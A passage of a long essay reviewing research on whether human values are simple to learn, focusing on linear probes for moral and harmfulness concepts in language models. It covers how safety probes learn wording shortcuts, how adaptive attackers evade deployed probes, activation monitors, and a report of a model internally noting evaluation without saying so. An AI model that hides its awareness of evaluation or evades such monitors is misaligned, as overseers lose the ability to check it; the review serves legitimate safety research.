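The limit is too loose to show that values are easy to learn. For a rule of 6.2 billion bits, the formula for sufficient examples gives about 86 billion labelled cases to get the error below 5 percent. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* guesses that human values have a description shorter than a gigabyte and expects a smart AI system to learn them, but considers them far too complicated for developers to write down as a goal. The genome also doesn't contain what people learn from their parents, culture and experience. And it produces a person only inside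 a cell, in a suitable environment, so 775 megabytes is a limit on what evolution contributes when the cell and environment are already in place.

The innate part may be much smaller. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies human drives, estimates in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that the drives behind compassion and similar motives amount to perhaps hundreds of lines of code. Five hundred lines of 40 characters each would be 160,000 bits, for which the formula gives about 2.2 million examples. But nobody knows what the lines are, and Byrnes doesn't see how a simple solution helps while it remains unknown.

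Byrnes also argues that a simple reward can produce very complicated preferences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, which takes a line or two of code. After training, its evaluations of positions contained millions of bits. If its designers had reversed the sign of the reward, it would have learned very different preferences. Byrnes says that the human brain similarly has a short innate reward function, while adults' preferences contain at least millions of bits. A newborn with a different reward function, he says, would grow into an adult with very different preferences. His opponent replied that brains are less sensitive to such changes than the example suggests, and that what a system learns depends more on its training data.

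AlphaZero's judgements still have a small Kolmogorov complexity, because anyone with the rules of chess, the training code and its random numbers could in principle regenerate them. Human preferences differ because a lifetime of experience adds information that neither the genome nor the reward function contains. People may disagree about whether human values are simple because some mean the innate drives and others mean the more complicated preferences of adults.

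Training with human feedback targets adult preferences rather than the innate drives behind them. Byrnes illustrates the difference with laughter. The innate drive behind it may involve hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and it looks nothing like an adult's sense of humor. A reward model learns something like the sense of humor. So even if the innate drives are simple, that doesn't show that a reward model has captured what people want. Byrnes says he might well accept that it has, but he would base that on direct evidence about adult preferences.

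### Learning values before dangerous skills

Belrose and Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. One of its arguments is that an AI system will learn human values before it becomes dangerous. Almost everyone in a society shares and understands its values, and children learn them within a few years, so Belrose and Pope infer that values can't be very complex. Science and technology can become far more complicated, because specialists each master only a part. A system that learned morality first would want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful.

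The fact that children learn ethical concepts quickly is weak evidence that those concepts are simple. Almost every child also learns the grammar of a language within a few years, yet a reference grammar of English can run to more than 1,800 pages. Children may learn these things quickly because the human brain already contains much of what the task requires. Grammar does support the claim about the order of learning, though, because language models also learn it long before they can do advanced science. Reblitz-Richardson's probes support the same claim, since they could detect moral topics early in pretraining, but a model can recognize that a sentence is about harm without basing its decisions on that.

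Soares raises this objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He says the essay confuses an AI system's ability to work out what humans want, which nobody disputed, with its caring about what they want. Pope replies that Soares misread the argument. Pope and Belrose had claimed that human values are easier to "internalize" and connect to decision-making than other features a system might base its decisions on. They expect any natural path to more capable AI to produce an aligned system before one that could destroy civilization.

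That is a stronger claim than that values are easy to know, and it needs evidence about what drives a system's decisions. It also requires early values to survive later training. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that they need not. As training builds more general problem-solving into a network, the new machinery can score well with many different goals, including by pretending to share the intended ones, so training need not preserve the old goals. But that argument doesn't show that training would replace goals that already work. Researchers could test this by instilling a value early, continuing to train the model on unrelated skills, and checking whether its choices still depend on the value.

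Byrnes thinks that the essay's arguments apply only to systems trained much like current language models. After pretraining, a language model outputs the text it predicts. If it predicts a kind reply, it gives one, without also needing a desire to be kind. The human brain separates expectations from desires, and people imitate others only when they want to. Byrnes predicts in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that the most powerful future systems will be more like brains in this respect. Such a system could learn all about human values from text, but its designers would still have to give it a reason to act on them.

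## Can right and wrong be read from a model's activations?

If a language model learns about human values by predicting text, its activations should contain some trace of those values. Researchers usually look for it with linear probes. These probes can separate sentences about moral matters from neutral ones almost perfectly, but they can succeed for reasons that have little to do with right and wrong.

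### How to build a probe

Building a probe starts with pairs of sentences that differ only in the property of interest. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", with 40 for each of six moral foundations. The sentences in each pair share their grammar and most of their words, so the probe can't separate them by length or style.

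The model then reads each sentence, and the researcher records the activations at one layer. Reblitz-Richardson averaged those for all the pieces of a sentence into a single list of 2,048 numbers, h. Most of the pairs (192) went into a training set, and the other 48 stayed out of it for testing. The probe has a list of weights w and a constant b, and it turns each h into a probability:

P(moral) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

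Here w · h is the weighted sum. The probability is 50 percent if w · h + b is 0 and 88 percent if it is 2. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels higher probabilities. The probe is judged by its accuracy on the 48 pairs not used in training.

A simpler method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for the moral sentences, averages those for the neutral ones, and subtracts:

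v = mean(h for moral sentences) − mean(h for neutral sentences)

The direction, v, is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Because this method involves no fitting, it is less likely than a trained probe to pick up quirks of individual sentences, but v includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the moral sentences mention people more often, v will partly represent mentions of people. A trained probe can have the same problem.

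Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. A successful probe shows only that a flat boundary separates the examples, which is a weaker claim. A probe can also fail when the activations do contain information about the concept. For example, the activations for moral sentences could surround those for neutral ones like a ring around a disc, and no flat boundary would separate the two.

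### From sentence embeddings to large language models

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found an early example of a moral direction in BERT, a language model from Google. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and used a version of BERT to turn each question into a list of numbers called a sentence embedding. They then computed the direction along which these embeddings varied most, which accounted for about 26 percent of the variation.

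Across about a hundred questions, positions along this direction correlated strongly with human answers, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online. The scores also partly reflected context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, close to "eating humans" at −0.7, while the online participants rated eating meat at 0.8.

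The result depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues had picked clearly positive, neutral and negative ones. When they used random verbs instead, the main direction correlated moderately with human opinion or not at all. So the embeddings contained moral evaluation, but it was not the main difference between actions in general.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues named the general approach representation engineering and extended it to large language models and to concepts such as truthfulness. More recent studies use newer models and stricter comparisons. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed differences in means for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they used scenarios that break a social convention but no moral rule. They then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled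 by moral foundation, without showing the models the labels. The directions broadly agreed with the labels.

### How early moral content becomes readable

Reblitz-Richardson tested the moral probe on 37 versions of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps of pretraining. Average accuracy across the 16 layers was 59 percent before training, 73 percent after 1,000 steps and 94 percent after 4,000. It then stayed at about 95 percent. The first 4,000 steps covered less than half a percent of the model's total training text. In the finished model, accuracy was 94 to 97 percent even in the first four layers.

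Accuracy can't reveal changes after that point, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise it took to make a probe fail. The test adds a random number to every entry of an activation and increases the noise until the probe's accuracy falls below 60 percent. This noise level is called the critical noise. Averaged over layers, it fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which suggests that the representation became more fragile.

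But most of the change came from the size of the activations. Entries typically have a size of about 0.13 in early layers and 1.0 in late layers, so noise of 0.3 swamps the early layers but barely affects the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, the critical noise hardly changed, from 13.8 to 15.0. Without rescaling, it rose from 5.3 to 6.2 late in training in a related model with 7 billion parameters. The rescaled figures don't support the claim in Reblitz-Richardson's later paper on moral foundations that the encoding grows more robust throughout training.

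One difference in robustness remained after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early version of the model, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Probes on all three copies were 74 to 75 percent accurate. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated the least noise, 1.37 after rescaling compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others, though its difference from the copy trained on stories was barely significant.

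*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the measurements on OLMoE, a model of similar width and depth. Each of its layers contains 64 small networks called experts, only 8 of which process any given piece of text. The best probes on OLMoE and OLMo-2 were equally accurate, each classifying 95 of 96 test sentences correctly (99.0 percent). Moral content could also be read from almost every expert separately. Of 1,024 probes, one for each expert in each layer, 1,020 scored above 75 percent. At the best layer, the experts' average accuracy was 92.1 percent after 5,000 training steps and 93.7 percent after 1.2 million, so it levelled off early here too.

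OLMoE's average critical noise was 0.92, compared with 3.81 for OLMo-2. Reblitz-Richardson traces the gap to the experts' combined output, which is on average 74 times smaller than the output of the corresponding part of OLMo-2. The later paper also attributes the gap to activation size, based on a rescaled comparison. The gap could still matter in practice, for example if fine-tuning changes activations by a fixed amount, but it doesn't show that OLMoE has a poorer concept of morality.

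### What does accuracy prove?

A perfect score on the training sentences proves nothing when there are fewer sentences than dimensions. If three points on a sheet of paper are not all on one line, a straight line can separate them by label no matter how two labels are assigned. No straight line can do this for the four corners of a square if one pair of opposite corners has one label and the other pair has the other. Thomas Cover published a theorem in 1965 that gives the general count. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce every possible labelling of up to 2,049 points in general position, and exactly half of the labellings of 4,098.

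A probe could have fitted the labels of all 384 sentences in Reblitz-Richardson's training set even if they had been assigned by coin toss, but it would have been right only about half the time on new sentences labelled the same way. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out pairs. The 99.0 percent figure may still be slightly inflated, because it is the best result from 16 layers, all scored on the same 96 sentences. The 95 percent average across layers avoids this problem.

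Held-out accuracy can also mislead if the same words appear in training and testing, because a probe can memorize their labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word a fixed random label, like the random tags in the ELMo example from the first section, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the ELMo example it was −2.6 points, meaning the probe did better on the random tags than on grammar.

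Voita and Titov's description-length probing also accounts for how quickly a probe learns. Suppose a sender has to transmit a label, either "moral" or "neutral", for each of 16 sentences. Without a probe, this takes 16 bits. With one, the sender transmits the first four labels in 4 bits, and both sides train a probe on them. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 80 percent for each of the next four sentences, each of those labels takes −log2(0.8), or 0.32 bits. If both sides retrain the probe on all eight labels and the probability rises to 95 percent for each of the last eight sentences, those labels take 0.07 bits each. The total is 4 + 1.3 + 0.6 = 5.9 bits.

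A probe that learns more slowly might still be at chance on the second batch but reach the same accuracy by the last. Its total would be higher, at 4 + 4 + 0.6 = 8.6 bits. Confident mistakes raise the total sharply, since a correct label to which the probe assigned a probability of only 5 percent adds 4.3 bits.

These methods measure how easily a probe can learn the labels from the activations. They can't show whether the labels track morality or something correlated with it. If every sentence about wrongdoing in a dataset also contained an unpleasant word, a probe for unpleasant words would have high selectivity and a short code.

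### Vocabulary and wording

Much of the standard probe's accuracy could come from vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words was right on 86 percent of Reblitz-Richardson's standard moral dataset. The dataset's pairs also test only whether a sentence has moral content. Sheltering someone from a storm and betraying a friend both count as moral content, so a probe could score perfectly without distinguishing right from wrong.

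Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 more pairs in which the same act is good in one sentence and bad in the other. Someone lies to their parents to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him, or gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger or a "wealthy" one. Models learned to separate these pairs later than the standard ones, and a comparison with probes for sentiment and grammar suggests why:

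| What the probe separates | Accuracy from word counts alone | Step at which average probe accuracy reached 70% | Average accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral sentences | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Good and bad versions of the same act | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probe succeeded earlier on tasks where counting words worked better, so its early success is weak evidence that a model learns morality early.

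The 200 pairs come in four types, depending on whether the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the roles decide which act is better. Reblitz-Richardson got better evidence by training probes on three types and testing them on the fourth, which is a stricter test because the fourth shares almost none of the deciding words. In the finished model, the probes were right 85 percent of the time on average, compared with 60 percent for word counts. A list of good and bad words can't explain this. The pleasantness of single words can't either, since "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but belongs to the better act. The probes might still be detecting whether a sentence as a whole describes something pleasant.

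Wording can also mislead probes trained on standard benchmarks. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on ETHICS, a collection of scenarios about duties, consequences, character, justice and everyday morality. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy ranged from 84 percent on consequences to 95 percent on character. But when they rephrased the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. They concluded that the probes relied partly on how the benchmark was written. High accuracy on held-out scenarios had not revealed this, because those scenarios were written in the same way as the training ones.

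### Sentiment and emotional charge

Wrongdoing is usually unpleasant to read about, so a moral direction may partly track unpleasantness. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) computed a moral direction from 48 descriptions of good acts and 48 of bad ones. The direction tracked human ratings of 464 other scenarios and was unrelated to the size of animals, the temperature of US states or how wet the weather was. These controls show that the direction isn't a general scale from low to high, but none has much emotional charge, so they don't test whether it partly tracks unpleasantness.

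The same study found that many models mix up different kinds of goodness. People's ratings of the morality and grammar of a set of sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but those of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, correlated at 0.46. It rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Cho and colleagues report that sentiment doesn't explain a similar overlap between moral and economic value. This leaves open whether sentiment is part of the moral direction itself, and they acknowledge that the direction may combine several features.

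Emotion also affects models' moral verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding an emotion such as pride or fear to a scenario, without changing the act, reversed up to 20 percent of verdicts. Positive emotions made models rate the act as more acceptable, and negative ones as less acceptable. More capable models were less susceptible. So when a moral probe responds to emotional charge, the model itself may be mixing emotion with morality, and the probe may not be at fault.

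### Moral norms and other norms

Most of these studies compare moral sentences with neutral ones, or good acts with bad ones. But few people would call every bad act immoral. Examples include forgetting to check a tent before a camping trip and ignoring one's host at a party. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used such cases as controls in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed in morality, prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, along with neutral pairs, and kept the 227 on which five human raters agreed well enough. They tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

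They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. To measure a head's effect, they ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground", but replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, "Comforting a crying child at the playground". They then recorded how far the model's verdict moved. In one small model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones. But the average effect on moral pairs was only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about other norms, phrased in the same way, which suggests that the larger effects were mostly not specific to morality.

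The ten heads in each model that had seemed most specific to morality turned out to be general-purpose. When the prompt contained the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the other norms. Without that word, their share was about 10 percent smaller for moral pairs, and they played just as large a part in phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which don't involve judging anyone's conduct.

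Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that split another network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features that best separated moral from neutral prompts mostly detected the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally", and barely responded to moral phrases without the word.

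The models could still tell morality from other norms. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they ranked the correct standard highest of the five for 81 to 92 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Linear classifiers also identified the standard from the output of the ten heads, with a typical accuracy of 83 percent, but they did equally well with ten heads chosen at random. The models made little use of this information in their verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing or replacing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by only 2 to 11 percent, though it weakened the preference in other pairs even less.

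## What do probes for harmfulness detect?

Harmfulness is the moral concept developers most often probe for in practice, because they want AI systems to refuse requests that could hurt people. If it were one simple feature, a single direction would separate harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever their source. Language models do contain a signal for harmfulness that probes can detect, and it is distinct from the signal for refusing. But probes often learn how the harmful requests in a dataset are worded rather than harmfulness itself, and those that work better on new kinds of input needed more carefully prepared training data or a more complex design.

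### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so in most data the harmful requests and the refused requests are the same. Earlier research had found a single direction that largely controls whether a model refuses, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused.

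A chat model's prompt consists of the user's instruction followed by a few fixed markers that end the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they checked whether activations for the exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones.

| Type of request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
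|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

So activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but a few marker tokens later they group by what the model is about to do.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. In slides on the study, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle, so the harmfulness and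 refusal directions are slightly related but far from identical.

Pushing a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't be used to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No".

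The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal words. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement is weaker, because "No" is itself a refusal word. When the question is about a bomb, the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No". A reader raised a related doubt in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post about the study. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just elicit such words directly, and that it is an open question whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer.

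The harmfulness signal was also more robust than the refusals. It changed little when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and it stayed high for some of the prompts that got past a model's refusals. They used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activation falls into. With Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75 percent of harmful requests phrased persuasively, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. *HARC*, a 2026 paper on safety training, also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions in aligned models.

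This evidence does not show that harmfulness is a single feature. According to the researchers' post, harmfulness directions may vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. A general harmfulness direction may therefore be an average over several kinds of harm. Refusal looks simpler, but it is a behavior rather than a moral concept.

### Probes that learned the wording

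Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from one public collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions, and read the activation at the last piece of the prompt in the last layer. The probes did extremely well on new requests from the same collections and very badly on harmful requests from other collections:

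| Test requests | Accuracy | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| From the collections used in training | 99–100% | – |
| Harmless, from another collection | 79–95% | 4–21 |
| Harmful, from two other collections | 0–43% | 56–99 |

The two collections with the lowest scores contain only harmful requests, so a probe that calls every request harmless scores zero on them without having the two categories backwards. Averaging each probe's accuracy on unfamiliar harmful requests with its accuracy on unfamiliar harmless ones gives 45 to 64 percent, where guessing would give 50.

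To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent but keep the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models still classified 63 to 92 percent of these cleaned requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned requests from two of the collections, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of them as harmless. The probes had evidently relied on the typical phrasing of the harmful collections. They also reacted to single words, classifying 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

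The probes could fit their training labels by detecting either harmfulness or the phrasing of a particular collection, much as several goals can fit the same training data in Soares's argument. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the original collections, and usually above 95. Probes on early and middle layers failed in the same way as those on the last layer, and so did a small neural network used in place of the linear probe.

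When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of requests in each collection, including the collections on which the probes had failed. We can therefore infer little from the probes' failure about whether a model has an accurate concept of harm, but the failure does show that a probe can succeed on its own test data without detecting that concept.

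Some of the drop may also come from a probe's cut-off score. Suppose harmful requests score around 3 in training and harmless ones around −3, with the cut-off at zero. If unfamiliar harmful requests score −1 and unfamiliar harmless ones −4, the probe misses every harmful request, but moving the cut-off to −2.5 would separate them perfectly. We can't tell from the published accuracies whether a probe failed for this reason or because its direction doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. However, when Wang and colleagues plotted the activations along their main directions of variation, harmful requests lay close to their cleaned versions and away from requests from other collections. This suggests that a new cut-off would not have solved the whole problem.

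### What made later probes hold up

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, got much better results on unfamiliar text with a slightly different target. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as a request for medical advice.

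McKenzie and colleagues put much of their work into removing shortcuts from the training data. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and its first attempts signalled the stakes through a few obvious words. They then had it invent a wide range of situations before writing messages for each in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous examples, as well as those that a classifier that only counted words could label from giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial".

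They also varied the probe. Probes that read only the last piece of a conversation, as Wang and colleagues' did, consistently performed poorly. The best designs used every piece, either averaging the scores equally or weighting some pieces more than others. The more elaborate weighting helped only a little.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six outside collections, mostly written by people, including medical notes and messages about mental health. They measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. This is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Their best probe averaged more than 0.95 on the collections they used for development. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used significantly improved the probe.

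These numbers are not directly comparable with those in *False Sense of Security*, because a probe can rank examples well even if its cut-off is badly placed. McKenzie and colleagues also left out ambiguous conversations, which made their test easier. GPT-4o both wrote the training examples and labelled the test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned to detect what GPT-4o classes as high-stakes, although manual checks mostly confirmed its labels.

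A probe that ranks conversations well can still be too inaccurate to use as the only monitor. When the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones. If 100 conversations in 100,000 were high-stakes, it would flag 43 of them along with about 1,000 others, so about 1 flag in 24 would be correct. The best language model used as a monitor caught 55 percent at the same false-alarm rate, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task or its labels rather than from the probes.

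Google DeepMind faced a harder version of the problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble legitimate questions about defending a computer system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training on long prompts would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so they looked for probe designs that would work on long prompts after training on short ones.

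Averaging shows why length matters. Suppose a harmful passage has 20 pieces that each score 4, in a document whose other 9,980 pieces each score −1. The average for the passage alone is 4, but the average for the document is −0.99, so the probe misses the passage. One of the new designs, MultiMax, looks for high scores instead. A small neural network first transforms each piece's activation into a new vector, y. The probe then has several scoring vectors, v, and computes

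score = the sum, over all the vectors v, of the highest value of v · y anywhere in the text.

Harmless text can't lower this score. But a longer document contains more harmless passages that might score highly by accident, so the probe needs to be good at distinguishing attacks from harmless text that resembles them. Kramár and colleagues selected a different design as their best. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten pieces and keeps the highest.

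To generalize broadly, the probes needed varied training data as well as a good design. The data included conversations with several turns and harmless prompts chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. The best probes then performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did as monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A language model could decide the roughly 8 percent of prompts on which the probe was uncertain. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. These probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector, and prompts written to get around safety training remain difficult for them.

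How simple harmfulness looks therefore depends on what the probe has to do. McKenzie and colleagues' equal-weight average needs only one direction, yet it ranked conversations of ordinary length nearly as well as any other method once the training data were clean. This is evidence that the model's activations contain a fairly simple signal. The Gemini probe uses ten sets of weights on top of a small neural network, but part of this complexity is for locating a harmful passage rather than defining harm. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that combines neurons from many layers and generalizes better to unfamiliar benchmarks than open models built as safety filters. It is also harder to argue that a single direction accounts for cases near the boundary, where an attack and a defensive question may use the same words.

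The number of examples needed is also mixed evidence on whether harmfulness is a simple feature. A few dozen can adapt a probe to a new setting, which suggests that little information is missing, but they help this much only when added to a large, carefully filtered training set. Most of the effort in these studies went into ruling out other concepts that fit the same labels, which would be necessary even if harmfulness had a very short description given the model.

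### From probes to written descriptions

A probe can test only for the distinction its training labels mark. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool, built at Anthropic, that needs no labels. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented internally that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

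Because the tool is trained without labels, it can't be misled by a labelled dataset whose harmful examples all come from one source. But its training rewards descriptions that allow the activation to be reconstructed, even if they aren't accurate, and the model that writes them is also influenced by patterns it learned from other text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that such descriptions can leave out information or add plausible details that the activation doesn't support. A description that mentions a harmful request is therefore tentative evidence that should be checked by other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their findings on Claude.

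Anthropic also wants to monitor models through their activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks fully to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, the usual way to monitor it, may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

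## Is moral goodness one direction or many?

A general direction for harmfulness may be an average over several kinds of harm, and the same could be true of morality. A network might have one direction for moral goodness, a separate direction for each moral concern, or something in between. A single direction would give the network a total score it can use to settle a conflict between two values. With several directions, some mechanism has to weigh them against each other, and specifying that mechanism takes additional bits.

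### Three possible geometries

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three possibilities by the average cosine similarity among the directions for six moral foundations, taken over all 15 pairs. If the average is close to 1, the directions have collapsed into one, and all six probes detect much the same thing. If it is close to 0, the directions are isolated, and the network represents care and fairness, for example, as unrelated. In the middle case, which Reblitz-Richardson calls integration, the directions are distinct but share a component.

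A simple formula gives the size of the common component. If every pair among k directions has cosine c, the single direction that summarizes them best accounts for this share of their squared length:

share = (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

For six directions, the share is 100 percent when c is 1, 17 percent when c is 0, and 38 percent when c is 0.26.

The cosine between two directions also predicts side effects. If the cosine is 0.26, moving an activation one unit along one direction moves it 0.26 units along the other. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, moving a word along one scale of meaning also changed the models' answers about other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine.

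### Six foundations in three small models

Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the 40 sentence pairs for each foundation from handwritten examples. The directions are the probes' weights, rescaled to length 1.

In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer, and every pair of foundations had a positive cosine. An average of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The results were similar for OLMoE (0.22 to 0.29) and for OLMo-2 7B (0.19 to 0.24), so all three models fall in the middle case.

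However, the method itself can produce a positive cosine. If six probes are all trained to distinguish striking sentences from the same bland ones, each will partly learn to detect blandness. Reblitz-Richardson measured this effect with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

| Six concepts | Comparison sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Matched separately for each concept | 0.013 |
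| Moral foundations | Matched separately for each foundation | 0.26 |
| Non-moral | One set shared by all concepts | 0.53 |

Even unrelated concepts appear to have a lot in common when they share a comparison set, but with matched sentences only the moral foundations do. The non-moral probes were as accurate as the moral ones, so their low cosine similarity isn't due to a failure to learn.

The common component may still not be moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the obvious control of comparing several kinds of emotional but non-moral sentences. The non-moral concepts are also more varied than the moral ones. There is no reason to expect tense and topic to resemble each other, whereas care and fairness belong to one category. Six sports or six kinds of illness would be a fairer comparison, and they might have a common component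 too.

The size of the component is also uncertain. Noise in the estimated directions pulls their cosines towards zero. If each estimate had a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and the errors were unrelated, a measured cosine of 0.26 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.41 (0.26 / 0.8²). The result also depends on how the directions are estimated. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine was 0.41 for differences between average activations and 0.22 for probe weights.

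The paper also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions", the number needed to account for 90 percent of their variation around their average. This result rules out collapse, but it isn't evidence for many dimensions, because five is the maximum for six directions and six random directions reach it too. It also can't distinguish integration from isolation.

The common component formed early in pretraining. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.34 after 5,000. It then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model apparently learned something general about moral text first and separated the foundations a little more afterwards.

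To check that the pattern didn't depend on machine-written sentences, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The cosines between foundations were again positive. But each foundation's direction from these scenarios had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its direction from the machine-written dataset, while different foundations within the machine-written dataset averaged 0.41 by the same method. Part of the gap arises because five scenarios per foundation give noisy directions. Still, it is hard to speak of a single direction for care when the result depends so heavily on which sentences define it.

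### Which foundations lie close together?

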